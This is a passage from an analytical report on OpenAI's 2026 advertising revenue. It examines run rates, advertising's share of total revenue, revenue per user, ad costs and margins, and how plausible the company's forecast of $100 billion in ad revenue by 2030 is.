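This conclusion doesn't depend on the growth assumptions. Suppose, very generously, that the run rate jumped to $1 billion the day after the March announcement and to $2 billion right after the August one, then stayed at $3 billion from Cyber Monday to the end of the year. Ads would still have earned only about $1.2 billion, less than half the target.

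The result would be different if OpenAI had meant a run rate of $2.5 billion by the end of December. On Friar's figures, ads exceeded that pace on Cyber Monday. If the run rate excluding the holiday increase kept doubling every 87 days after Thanksgiving, it would pass $2.5 billion around December 24.

The sources support the stricter reading, that the $2.5 billion target means revenue earned during the year and not a run rate. Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected "$2.5 billion in ad revenue this year", but used "annual recurring revenue" for the $100 million pace in March. The $2.5 billion was also the first in a series of yearly revenue forecasts. eMarketer's *OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenues this year* (2026) also treated it as revenue for the year. In August, eMarketer reported that its analyst Nate Elliot contrasted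 the run rate with "actual revenue" and called the target "all but impossible" to meet.

There is a little doubt about whether the $2.5 billion forecast means revenue for the year or a year-end run rate. Axios relied on one unnamed source, and a month later it confused revenue and run rate when reporting the March figure. EMARKETER described the target as an ad revenue goal "by the end of 2026", which could mean a year-end pace. But none of these sources says that OpenAI set a run-rate target. If OpenAI announces in January that ads are running above $2.5 billion a year, that will not mean it met the forecast it gave investors.

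### What to ask about the next figure

The most useful addition to any future run rate would be the dates it is based on. A $3 billion run rate based on the 30 days to January 31 would mean that OpenAI had earned about $247 million in a month with no major shopping holiday, while a $3 billion run rate reported after Cyber Monday may mean that it earned $8.2 million in a single day. EconoTimes noted that later figures could show whether the December pace had lasted, and a figure for late January or February would be a fairly hard test. If the run rate is still close to $3 billion then, Cyber Monday was an early sign of where the business was going. A figure near $2 billion would suggest that growth had stalled once the holiday spending ended, though some of the weakness might be seasonal.

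The run-rate figures may also need adjusting for refunds and credits, because OpenAI has not said whether it has already subtracted them. Ad platforms often give new customers free credit, and they may refund money for accidental or fraudulent clicks. If 10,000 new advertisers each used $500 of free credit, OpenAI would have delivered $5 million worth of ads without being paid for them, equal to almost two days of revenue at the August pace. A run rate based on the value of ads delivered would include that $5 million, but recognized revenue should not.

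The figure could also be either gross or net of what partners keep. Suppose an advertiser spends $100 on ChatGPT ads through another company's software, and that company keeps $15. OpenAI could count $100 (gross) or $85 (net). This choice has already caused confusion about OpenAI's total revenue. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put the company-wide run rate at $50 billion in October. Earlier reports of about $70 billion had counted sales through partners in full.

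The difference between gross and net revenue is probably much smaller for ads, but it will grow if OpenAI fills more of its unsold ad space through partners such as Magnite and PubMatic. If OpenAI switched from reporting net revenue to reporting gross revenue between two announcements, its ad business would appear to have grown even if OpenAI had kept no more money than before.

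## How ads compare with subscriptions, enterprise sales and the API

Just before the 2026 holidays, advertising made up about 4% of OpenAI's revenue. Nearly all the rest came from customers who pay to use its models, split roughly evenly between individuals and businesses.

### OpenAI's revenue in 2026

OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, according to Sacra's company profile *OpenAI*. Third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes that figure to an unnamed person familiar with the results, which OpenAI shared with investors on November 10.

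Growth then seems to have stopped. Forlini, citing The Wall Street Journal, put the annualized run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. That was about 20% below internal expectations, which implies that OpenAI had expected about $62 billion. The Journal partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model.

OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business" and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. That quarter ended on September 30, before the two months the report covered, October and November. If revenue stays at an annual pace of $50 billion through December, OpenAI will take in about $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter and $35 billion in the year.

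### How the revenue divides

OpenAI names four revenue lines, but its executives usually give figures for only two groups, consumer and enterprise. In April, Dresser (2026), in *The next phase of enterprise AI*, expected enterprise revenue to match consumer revenue by the end of the year. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reported that Friar had said the split was 60-40 in consumer's favor at the start of the year and that enterprise was already ahead. In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that most revenue came from business customers, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

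*曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) summarizes a Yahoo Finance interview with Friar that provides the most detailed figures for the third quarter. Enterprise revenue doubled from the previous quarter and consumer revenue rose 20%, leaving each at about half the total. Total revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, which implies that enterprise revenue grew from about $2.5 billion to $4.9 billion and consumer revenue from about $4.2 billion to $5.1 billion.

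However, enterprise would then have been only 37% of second-quarter revenue. Friar said in September that the two halves were roughly even by midyear, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Offers AI For Chip Design, Touts Cost Advantage Over Open-Source*. If they had been even throughout the second quarter, the same growth rates would have put enterprise above 60% of revenue in the third. Part of the discrepancy may come from mixing quarterly revenue with run rates. Enterprise probably supplied between 50% and 60% of third-quarter revenue.

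The four revenue sources overlap, so they are hard to separate. 孙 counts both ads and subscriptions as consumer revenue, and most API revenue probably falls under enterprise. A programmer who personally pays for Plus and uses it at work probably counts as a consumer.

OpenAI does not publish API revenue, but a rough calculation suggests it exceeds ad revenue. In April, the API was processing more than 15 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a minute, or about 7.9 quadrillion a year. At that volume, an average price of just over 25 cents per million tokens would bring in more than $2 billion a year. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, launched at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Discounts for repeated input lower the average price, but probably not by enough to bring API revenue below ad revenue.

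### Advertising's share

The next table compares ad revenue with company revenue. The quarterly and annual ad figures are the estimates derived earlier from OpenAI's run rates.

| Measure | Ads | Whole company | Ad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September | $0.21–0.24 billion | $10 billion | 2.1–2.4% |
| Run rate, August | $1 billion | $40 billion | 2.5% |
| Run rate, before the holidays | $2 billion | $50 billion | 4% |
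| Run rate, Cyber Monday | $3 billion | $50 billion | 6% |
| Revenue, all of 2026 | $0.7–0.95 billion | About $35 billion | 2–2.7% |

The 4% figure is the best estimate of advertising's current share. The 6% figure is too high because it probably compares a single day's ad sales with a company run rate based on a longer period. The August share may also be slightly high, since the $40 billion run rate dates from July. Sacra's growth figures through mid-August suggest that the company's run rate had reached about $45 billion, which would make the ad share 2.2%.

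Between late September and Thanksgiving, the ad run rate rose from just over $1 billion to $2 billion, while OpenAI's total run rate stayed at about $50 billion. If those figures were exact, the run rate of the other revenue lines would have fallen by nearly $1 billion, but reporters rounded the total too heavily to be sure.

### Why $70 billion became $50 billion

OpenAI's company-wide run rate of about $70 billion, reported in September, was gross, and the corrected figure of about $50 billion was net. The higher figure was an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's sales would look like under Anthropic's method. Mills explains that Anthropic reports its sales through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google gross, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales. US accounting rules allow both methods, because the treatment depends on which company controls the customer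 relationship and is responsible for delivering the product.

The $20 billion difference is surprisingly large. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what customers spend through them, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, which carries a Reuters analysis. If OpenAI's partners also kept 16%, they would have to sell $125 billion of its services a year to keep $20 billion. That is far more than OpenAI's total revenue under either method, so its partners must keep a much larger share. At 80%, for example, they would sell $25 billion a year and pass on $5 billion.

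The accounting difference therefore affects how far OpenAI appears to trail Anthropic, which reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The table assumes that the gap between $50 billion and $70 billion applied throughout the quarter, and that half of Anthropic's revenue still came through cloud partners, as it did last year.

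| Third-quarter revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI as a share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each company counts it | $10 billion | $17 billion | 59% |
| Counting partner sales in full for both | $14 billion | $17 billion | 83% |
| Leaving out the partners' cut for both | $10 billion | $15.6 billion | 64% |

OpenAI's revenue is lower in every comparison, but the reported figures show a wider gap than either method does when applied to both companies. The method does not change either company's profit in dollars, because a partner's cut reduces profit whether the company subtracts it before or after reporting revenue.

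The $50 billion total is the right base for calculating advertising's share because it is closer to the revenue OpenAI books. Dividing the $2 billion pace of ad revenue by $70 billion would give 2.9%, but that total includes money OpenAI's partners keep.

### Is advertising large enough to matter?

A diversified business has several sources of revenue that are large enough to matter, don't all fall together, and earn a profit. Advertising is not yet large enough. Without ads, OpenAI's run rate would fall from $50 billion to $48 billion. The ad business is about a sixth the size of the $12 billion shortfall against internal expectations.

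A standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of each line's share of revenue, gives a similar answer. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized lines that would make a business equally concentrated. With enterprise at 50%, consumer subscriptions at 46% and ads at 4%, that number is about 2.2, compared with 2.0 without ads. OpenAI did become more diversified in 2026, mainly because enterprise grew from about 40% of revenue to half or more.

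OpenAI's case for advertising is stronger on growth than on size. The growth paths used earlier imply ad revenue of $57 million to $98 million in the second quarter and an increase of roughly $145 million in the third. That is only 4% of the $3.3 billion increase in total revenue. But consumer revenue rose by about $0.7 billion to $0.85 billion, and if OpenAI includes ads in that figure, as 孙 does, they supplied between a sixth and a fifth of the increase. Enterprise revenue is growing much faster than consumer revenue.

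### Would ads hold up if another line fell?

Advertising is most useful as protection against a fall in enterprise spending. Retailers and travel companies pay for ads from their marketing budgets, while businesses that use OpenAI's models usually pay from software or engineering budgets. A bank could move its programmers from OpenAI to Anthropic without affecting what a shoe shop spends on ChatGPT ads.

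The enterprise business does face this kind of pressure. Friar told shareholders that customers had moved on from "tokenmaxxing", or running up open-ended AI bills, and now cared about what they got for their money. OpenAI had recently cut the price of its Luna model by 80%, and usage rose about tenfold. If customers kept using the model in the same way, revenue from it would have doubled. If usage had risen only fourfold, revenue would have fallen by a fifth.

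When competition forces OpenAI to lower its API prices, it earns less from each token it sells. It doesn't sell the tokens in a free user's conversation, so they are purely a cost. If better chips or more efficient models make tokens cheaper to produce, API customers may demand most of the saving, but advertisers have no obvious reason to pay less. This difference is a good argument for having an ad business, even if ads remain much smaller than the API.

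Ads offer almost no protection if people leave ChatGPT. If ChatGPT lost a fifth of its users on every tier, consumer subscriptions would lose about $4.6 billion of their $23 billion annual pace, and ads would lose $0.4 billion. Enterprise sales might suffer too. Dresser argues that companies find ChatGPT easier to introduce because employees already use it at home, so a smaller consumer audience would weaken one of OpenAI's selling points. A recession could also reduce several sources of revenue, since companies often cut marketing and software budgets together.

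Ad revenue could hold up when other revenue falls and still be too small to make up the loss. If enterprise revenue fell by 20%, OpenAI would lose about $5 billion a year, and ads would have to grow from $2 billion to $7 billion to replace it. Ad revenue recently grew while the company's total was flat, which is an encouraging sign that it can grow independently of the other sources. But this is weak evidence, because it covers only two months, which included new markets and the start of the holiday season.

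### What each user brings in

Before the holidays, ads were bringing in $2 billion a year at their current pace, or about $2 for each of roughly a billion weekly users. With October's audience of 1.2 billion, that falls to $1.67. A US subscriber to Go pays $96 a year, about as much as ads bring in from 57 average users. Even in India, where Go costs about $4.40 a month according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a subscriber pays about $53 a year.

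These averages understate what OpenAI earns from people who see ads. The 1.2 billion includes many people who can't see ads or have turned them off, and others who rarely ask about anything advertisers sell. In March, roughly one in five eligible users saw an ad on a given day. If only that share of the 1.2 billion ever saw ads, revenue would be about $8.30 per viewer. Many more must see at least one ad over a year, so the true figure is probably between $1.67 and $8.30.

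The Go comparison also measures average ad revenue per user worldwide against an American subscription price. Advertisers usually pay more to reach people in rich countries, and OpenAI has sold ads in the US for longer than anywhere else. If Americans made up a tenth of users and supplied 60% of ad revenue, each American would bring in $10 a year and each user elsewhere about 74 cents. OpenAI has not published the actual shares.

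Small amounts of revenue per user matter because most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. 孙 reports that nearly 100 million people, about 8.5% of weekly users, were paying in the third quarter, which leaves roughly 1.1 billion free users. If OpenAI earned one more dollar a year from each of them, its annual revenue would rise by about $1.1 billion. To earn the same amount from Go, it would need more than 11 million new subscribers at the US price.

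OpenAI added about 22 million paying users and 200 million free ones in the third quarter. At $1.67 each, the new free users would bring in about $330 million a year from ads. The new paying users would bring in at least three times as much, since their subscriptions would total almost $1.2 billion even if they had all chosen Go at the Indian price.

### Does advertising earn a margin?

OpenAI has published neither the profit on its ads nor the cost of serving a free user. The profit depends partly on which costs are assigned to the ad business. OpenAI was already serving free users before it sold any ads, so one could reasonably count only the additional costs, such as sales staff, ad reviews and the software that selects ads. By that measure, which is the right one for deciding whether OpenAI should keep selling ads, the margin may already be high.

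It would be too generous for judging whether a free, ad-supported ChatGPT can pay for itself. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* noted that premium subscriptions had until then fully subsidized the free tier. To replace that subsidy, ads would have to cover the cost of free users' conversations as well.

Sacra projects that OpenAI will spend $14.1 billion in 2026 on inference, the computing needed to run its models for users. Ad revenue at an annual pace of $2 billion would cover the cost of serving free users only if they accounted for less than about 14% of that bill. If they accounted for a quarter, ads would cover a little over half of their cost. Free users make up more than 90% of ChatGPT's audience, but businesses and subscribers use far more computing per person, especially when they leave coding agents to work for hours.

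The table gives another rough estimate, based on the October API prices that Sacra lists for two OpenAI models. It shows the annual price of a user's messages if the model reads 2,000 tokens per message, including earlier parts of the conversation, and writes 500.

| Messages per week | GPT-6 Luna, the small model | GPT-6.1 Sol, the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.12 | $2.34 |
| 20 | $0.47 | $9.36 |
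| 70 | $1.64 | $32.76 |

Average ad revenue of $1.67 would just cover the cost of ten messages a day on Luna, but fewer than four messages a week on Sol. Whether ads cover the cost of serving a user depends more on the model than on any plausible difference in how much people use ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore has a strong incentive to use small models to answer as many free questions as it can.

These are prices, and OpenAI's own costs could be well below them. But the table leaves out web searches, voice conversations and images. ChatGPT users generate 1.5 billion images a week, according to Sacra, an average of more than one per weekly user. For some free users, images could easily cost OpenAI more than text.

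Twenty messages a week now cost $0.47 a year, but would have cost $5.20 at GPT-5.6 Luna's launch prices. If OpenAI's own costs have fallen anywhere near as quickly, ads may now cover ordinary text conversations for many free users, which would have been much harder a few months earlier. Some countries differ greatly from the average, though. A message from India costs about as much to answer as one from the United States, but an advertiser will usually pay much less to appear beneath it.

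## What the forecast of $100 billion by 2030 requires

To earn $100 billion from ads in 2030, OpenAI would need to raise its ad revenue to 50 times the pace it had reached just before the 2026 holidays. Its forecast assumes a little more than twice as many users, so ads would have to bring in about 22 times as much per user. The growth in users is plausible, but there is much less evidence for the growth in revenue per user.

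### The April projections

The table shows the ad revenue OpenAI told investors to expect, as Axios reported in April. The last column applies the same growth factors to $0.8 billion, the rough estimate of actual ad revenue in 2026.

| Year | OpenAI's forecast | Growth on the year before | Same growth from $0.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | – | $0.8 billion |
| 2027 | $11 billion | 4.4 times | $3.5 billion |
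| 2028 | $25 billion | 2.3 times | $8 billion |
| 2029 | $53 billion | 2.1 times | $17 billion |
| 2030 | $100 billion | 1.9 times | $32 billion |

The Information reported almost the same forecast, with ad revenue of $2.4 billion in 2026 and $102 billion in 2030. Two months earlier, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) had reported OpenAI's projection for the whole company. *OpenAI projects its advertising business will hit $102B in revenue by 2030* (Shopifreaks, 2026) puts ads at 36% of projected revenue in 2030, compared with about 4% now.

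The April forecasts add up to $191.5 billion from ads alone, more than OpenAI had previously expected. Around the time OpenAI announced its ad plans, The Information reported that the company projected a total of $110 billion in revenue from nonpaying users through 2030, a figure that presumably included shopping as well as ads.

OpenAI does not appear to have revised the April figures. Axios repeated the 2026 and 2030 goals in May, and EMARKETER was still using them at the end of August. But ads will earn only about a third of the 2026 target. From that lower base, ad revenue would reach only $32 billion in 2030 even if it grew at the forecast rate every year from 2027 onward.

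The next target, $11 billion in 2027, is much harder to reach than it looked in April. If the run rate starts the year at $2 billion and rises by the same amount every day, it has to reach $20 billion by the end of December. It would have to rise by about $49 million a day, compared with about $11 million a day in the autumn of 2026. At the autumn rate, ads would earn roughly $4 billion in 2027.

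If the run rate instead kept doubling every 87 days, as it did in the autumn, ads would earn almost $12 billion in 2027. However, percentage growth had already slowed since the summer, and it is usually harder to sustain as a business gets bigger. Ad revenue for 2027 seems likely to be between $4 billion and $12 billion, probably in the lower half of that range.

In April, Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, advised OpenAI to stop giving investors long-range forecasts, and quoted the investor Jim Chanos, who suggested they were maybe "just guesses". That description is fair for the 2030 forecast, because OpenAI had been selling ads for only two months when it made the forecast. It is a little harsh for the 2027 figure, which outsiders can at least compare with recent growth.

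### How much each user would have to bring in

OpenAI's forecast assumes 2.75 billion weekly users in 2030, so $100 billion in advertising revenue would be about $36 per user. Before the 2026 holidays, the figure was $1.67.

Other accounts of the forecast give a higher figure for ad revenue per user. Shopifreaks reported that OpenAI expected it to rise from $3.50 in 2026 to $12 in 2027 and nearly $60 in 2030. Mobile Dev Memo's *How can ChatGPT reach $100BN in advertising revenue?*, an analysis from a trade blog, treated the $60 as an average for all users worldwide. That can't be right if the forecast's other figures are, since $60 from each of 2.75 billion people would be $165 billion, not $100 billion.

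Dividing $102 billion by $60 per person gives 1.7 billion people, or 62% of the expected weekly users. The same calculation for 2026 gives about 690 million people, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. OpenAI therefore probably counted only users who could see ads, leaving out subscribers to ad-free plans, people who are too young, and people in countries without ads.

Meta earned $57.03 per user across Facebook, Instagram and its other apps in 2025, according to Mobile Dev Memo. To meet its forecast, OpenAI would have to earn slightly more than that per ChatGPT user who can see ads. It would have less than five years to reach that level, while Meta has spent about two decades building its ad business.

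The forecast depends on the same three factors as today's ad revenue: users, ads per user and price per ad.

### Users and countries

The forecast for users is the easiest part to believe. ChatGPT grew from just over 900 million weekly users at the end of March to 1.2 billion in October. To reach 2.75 billion by late 2030, it would have to grow by about 23% a year, and it grew by a third in those seven months. An ad-supported company can also reach an audience of that size, since Meta's revenue per user implies that more than three billion people use its apps.

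OpenAI has also opened new markets quickly. It announced 31 European markets in August, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. It added seven more on September 23, including Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines, for a total of more than 60 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 on October 21.

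The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gave the total number of countries with ads in October as 83. That is almost certainly a mistake, because the article also said ads had been available in 63 countries in September, and adding 26 makes 89.

Adding more countries will probably increase the audience faster than revenue. OpenAI already sells ads in the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, France, Japan, South Korea and Australia, where advertisers pay relatively well. To model the 2030 forecast, Mobile Dev Memo assumed only 10% of users would be in the United States and Canada by then, with 20% in Europe, 42% in Asia and the Pacific, and 28% elsewhere.

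On that assumption, 275 million people in the US and Canada would use ChatGPT every week. If ads shown to them brought in half of the $100 billion, that would be about $182 a year per person, nearly twice what an American now pays for a year of ChatGPT Go. Ads would also have to bring in about $20 a year from each user elsewhere, still 12 times the current worldwide average.

### What the jump in advertisers means

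The number of advertisers has grown even faster than the number of countries. The Information put it at 20,000 in late August. *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (Mandese, 2026) reported 60,000 on October 7 and 100,000 two weeks later.

OpenAI wrote that over 100,000 advertisers "have run campaigns" since the launch, a count that includes any that ran one campaign and left. The Information reported that more than 100,000 advertisers "now use" the platform, which is a stronger claim. OpenAI has not published how many advertisers are active or what share return after a first campaign.

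Revenue has grown much more slowly than the number of advertisers. In late August, ChatGPT advertising had a $1 billion annual run rate and 20,000 advertisers, an average of $50,000 a year each. Before the holidays, it had a $2 billion run rate and 100,000 advertisers, an average of $20,000. Average spending normally falls when a platform opens to small businesses, and more bidders should help raise prices. But at that average, OpenAI would need five million advertisers to earn $100 billion, so it also needs many existing advertisers to spend much more.

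### Ads per user and the price of each ad

OpenAI does not publish how many ads it shows or their average price. The next table gives the number of ads each weekly user would have to see at different prices per thousand showings (CPM).

| CPM | Ads per user per week before the 2026 holidays | Ads per user per week in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 3.2 | 70 |
| $25 | 1.3 | 28 |
| $40 | 0.8 | 17 |
| $60 | 0.5 | 12 |

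At $25 per thousand ads, reaching $100 billion would require showing the average user four ads a day. That average includes subscribers who see no ads and people who open ChatGPT only once a week. For someone who sends ten messages a day, four ads would mean an ad under 40% of answers. In June, Evertune estimated that about 12% of answers had one.

Many conversations are also poorly suited to advertising. Colin Fleming, a marketing executive at OpenAI, said in August that 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent", according to eMarketer. If the share were the same in 2030, that would be 550 million people a week, and OpenAI would have to earn about $3.50 a week from each of them, compared with 16 cents in 2026.

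One click can cost an advertiser $3.50, so OpenAI could reach its forecast if each of those 550 million people clicked on one ad a week. At a click rate of 1%, which is higher than the rate in the US, OpenAI would have to show each person 100 ads a week to get that one click.

OpenAI has room to show more ads. In May, AdExchanger's *Will OpenAI’s New Measurement Tools And Ads Manager Prove Its Worth* reported that early advertisers had struggled to spend their minimum budgets because there was too little ad space. Benji Shomair, an OpenAI vice president, described the company's approach as "deliberately conservative". By November, OpenAI was looking for outside help to fill unsold space, so the shortage had eased in at least some places.

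However, showing more ads tends to lower the price of each. Suppose 0.8% of showings lead to a click and advertisers pay $4 a click, which gives a CPM of $32. If OpenAI showed four times as many ads and the click rate fell by half, the CPM would fall to $16 and revenue would only double. Users might also leave if they saw too many ads.

Prices have fallen since the launch. Mobile Dev Memo wrote in April that the original $60 CPM "almost certainly couldn't hold" if OpenAI greatly expanded its ad space, and The Keyword later put it at $15 to $40, depending on the category. For the average price to rise while OpenAI shows more ads and expands into poorer countries, each ad would have to produce more sales. Mobile Dev Memo expected this to come from software that picks the people most likely to buy, which is how Meta and Google earn so much per user.

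OpenAI has done fairly well on this point. Mobile Dev Memo said it would doubt the ad business unless OpenAI added such software and much better measurement within six to twelve months, and OpenAI introduced bidding for conversions that summer. In April, the blog also roughly estimated that showing ads to free users everywhere would bring in just over $1 billion a year. Adjusting for user growth since then raises the estimate to about $1.4 billion. OpenAI reached $2 billion before the holidays without selling ads everywhere, so revenue per user has grown faster than expanding the pilot alone would explain.

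### Do the ads pay for advertisers?

Advertisers will keep paying $25 or $40 to show an ad a thousand times only if they earn the money back. Asad Awan, who leads monetization for OpenAI's ads team, told AdExchanger in May that OpenAI did not want advertisers "to take a risk and not get ROI" (return on investment). There is little public evidence on whether advertisers are getting that return.

In its August announcement, OpenAI cited an ecommerce advertiser that earned a threefold return on ad spend and a technology partner that said more than 80% of its ad-driven traffic from ChatGPT came from new customers. But MediaPost reported complaints from agencies that suggest the ads work less well than these examples imply.

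| Evidence | Sample | Period | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold return on ad spend | One advertiser, chosen by OpenAI | 28 days | Nothing |
| Over 80% of ad traffic from new customers | One partner, chosen by OpenAI | Not stated | Nothing |
| Agencies not seeing results | Agencies posting on LinkedIn, number unknown | Late August | Not known |
| US click rate below 1% | Southern's panel data | Published in September | Other countries, four of them above 1% |

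OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers to choose from, so it could have found one with a threefold return even if most were losing money. The agencies are also a poor sample, because people with bad results have more reason to complain in public. Still, their posts suggest that disappointing campaigns were common enough to become a topic of discussion, which fits the problems after the click that MediaPost described in August. Southern's data comes from outside OpenAI, but it covers only clicks, not sales. No independent test of conversion rates appears to be public.

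A threefold return isn't necessarily a profit either. It means every dollar spent on ads led to three dollars of sales, and the advertiser still has to pay for the goods. A shop that keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales after those costs makes $1.20 and comes out 20 cents ahead, while a shop that keeps 30 cents makes 90 cents and loses 10.

The calculated return also depends on how the advertiser decides which sales the ad produced. OpenAI did not explain this for its example. A common method, last-click attribution, credits the whole sale to the last ad the buyer clicked. Suppose a shop spends $10,000 on ChatGPT ads, and buyers who clicked on them spend $30,000. If $12,000 of those sales would have happened without the ads, the ads caused only $18,000 in sales, and the true return is 1.8 rather than 3. With a 40% margin, the shop appears to have made $2,000 after paying for the ads, but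 it lost $2,800.

Crediting ads for sales they didn't cause could be a large problem in ChatGPT, because ads often appear when people are close to buying something. Someone who asks ChatGPT to compare two brands of tent has probably already decided to buy a tent. The answer may also recommend the same brand as the ad below it, and a click on the ad then gets credit for a sale that the answer caused.

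Last-click attribution can also make a ChatGPT ad look less effective than it is. A user might notice a brand in ChatGPT, search for it on Google two days later, and click on a Google ad before buying. Google would get all the credit. Only experiments such as the regional ones OpenAI was exploring in October could show which error is larger.

The 80% figure is mildly encouraging because new customers are less likely to have bought from the shop anyway. But OpenAI did not say how much of the partner's traffic from Google or Meta ads was new. If that share was also 80%, ChatGPT offered no advantage in reaching new customers.

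Advertisers' spending over the next year will be better evidence than any of these examples. The run rate doubled in the autumn, which suggests that many advertisers found the results good enough to continue. But the number of advertisers had also grown about fivefold, so much of the money may have come from businesses trying ChatGPT ads for the first time.

### Comparison with Google and Facebook

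Battelle estimated that if OpenAI's ad business grew as quickly as Google's did in its first five years, it would fall $67 billion short of the 2030 forecast. That implies revenue of about $33 billion, or about 66 times the estimated half a billion dollars Battelle used for the first year, four years earlier.

OpenAI's original plan required ad revenue to grow from $2.5 billion to $100 billion, a factor of 40, which is less than Google's growth. Because the first year is weak, revenue would instead have to grow from about $0.8 billion, a factor of 125 and nearly twice Google's.

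The higher first-year estimate also makes Battelle's result less discouraging. If OpenAI's ad revenue grew at Google's pace, $0.8 billion would become about $53 billion by 2030. The full range of first-year estimates, $0.7 billion to $0.95 billion, would become $46 billion to $63 billion. OpenAI would still miss its target by at least $37 billion, but it would have one of the largest ad businesses in the world.

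Matching Google's pace would be hard, though, partly because OpenAI starts with a much larger audience. It already has 1.2 billion weekly users and can't multiply that number many times. It also has to grow from a larger revenue base. The forecast calls for $47 billion of additional ad revenue in 2030 alone, about a quarter of what Meta earned from ads in 2025.

OpenAI also can't rely on the shift to online advertising that helped Google and Facebook. A shoe company that spends $1 million on ChatGPT ads in 2028 will probably take much of it from its Google or Meta budget.

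The best argument for OpenAI, noted by Axios, is that chatbot users often state their goals directly, while Google and Meta built their businesses partly by inferring people's interests. A person who searches Google for "family tent" reveals much less than someone who tells ChatGPT about a budget, three children and a wet campsite in Wales. If OpenAI can use that information to match ads better, advertisers should be willing to pay more for each ad.

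OpenAI's ad business has started faster than Google's or Facebook's did, which partly supports this argument. But advertisers often try a new platform before they know whether it works, and click rates of around 1% don't yet suggest that ChatGPT's ads are exceptionally well matched.

### Competition for ad budgets

Google earned about $295 billion from advertising in 2025 and Meta about $196 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Projects Steep Advertising Growth, Targeting $100 Billion by 2030*. Battelle puts their combined share of digital ad spending at more than 50%, or 63% including Amazon and Apple. These figures imply that the market is worth somewhat less than $1 trillion a year, so OpenAI's forecast $100 billion would be at least a tenth of it.

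OpenAI could reach $100 billion without its rivals shrinking, as long as the market keeps growing. If digital advertising grew by 8% a year from about $980 billion, it would add roughly $350 billion in four years. OpenAI would need more than a quarter of that growth, and it will be competing for it with Google, Meta and Amazon, which have more data and much longer relationships with advertisers.

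Google is the most dangerous competitor because it can offer the same kind of ad. The Information reported that Google had taken steps to sell ads in its AI chatbot before OpenAI launched its own. In SE Ranking's July test, ads were about as common in AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, as in ChatGPT. Users also tell AI Mode what they want in full sentences, so OpenAI's advantage over ordinary search may not last against Google. Google already has many advertisers, who may find it easier to extend an existing campaign than to set up another one elsewhere.

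Other assistants could add to the competition. Microsoft also sells chatbot ads, according to an eMarketer forecast described in TechSpot's *OpenAI's ambitious ad revenue goals look like AI-generated money, analysis says* (2026). Anthropic's ad-free Claude won't compete for advertising budgets, but users who dislike ads could switch to it.

### What independent forecasters expect

EMARKETER projects that US spending on chatbot ads will reach $5.41 billion in 2030, for all companies combined. TechSpot described that figure as global, but EMARKETER gives it for the US only. OpenAI's $100 billion forecast is worldwide. If half of that came from the US, OpenAI would need more than nine times what EMARKETER expects all chatbots to earn from ads there.

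EMARKETER has been too pessimistic before. In July, it suggested that OpenAI could miss its 2026 target by 90%, earning only $250 million in ad revenue. OpenAI's run rates imply that it passed that amount in September and will earn roughly three times as much by the end of the year. The error was smaller if the July estimate counted only American revenue, as it may have. If EMARKETER's 2030 forecast is also too low by a factor of three, US chatbot ads would bring in about $16 billion, still far less than OpenAI needs.

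To meet the forecast, OpenAI would need a tenth of the digital ad market within four years. Advertisers so far spend only about 0.2% of their digital budgets on ChatGPT. TechSpot reported that the analysts did not consider OpenAI's goals impossible, but thought they would require advertisers to abandon search engines and social media for chatbots, which overstates the shift needed.

The investment research firm New Street Research expects ChatGPT's ad revenue to pass $100 billion in less than four years, according to MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue*. So at least one outside firm finds OpenAI's forecast credible. For New Street to be right, ad revenue would have to reach at least $2.5 billion in 2026 and then more than triple every year through 2030.

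## How ads could affect users' trust and paid subscriptions

Ads have not visibly driven large numbers of users away from ChatGPT, and more people pay for it now than before ads began. A greater risk is that users could come to believe advertisers influence the answers. Experiments suggest that such influence would be powerful and that most people would not notice it, so OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of answers is its most important statement about advertising.

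### What OpenAI promised and what outsiders can check

OpenAI published five advertising principles with its January announcement, and a shorter version still appears on its help page for users. Outsiders can check some of the principles much more easily than others.

| Principle | What OpenAI promises | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Ads support OpenAI's mission by making AI more accessible | Prices and free usage limits before and after ads | Whether ad money pays for free access |
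| Answer independence | Ads don't influence answers, and they are separate and clearly labeled | Labels, placement, and how often ChatGPT recommends advertisers | How OpenAI trains and chooses its models |
| Conversation privacy | Advertisers don't see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them user data | What Ads Manager shows advertisers and what data the ads transmit | How OpenAI uses the data internally |
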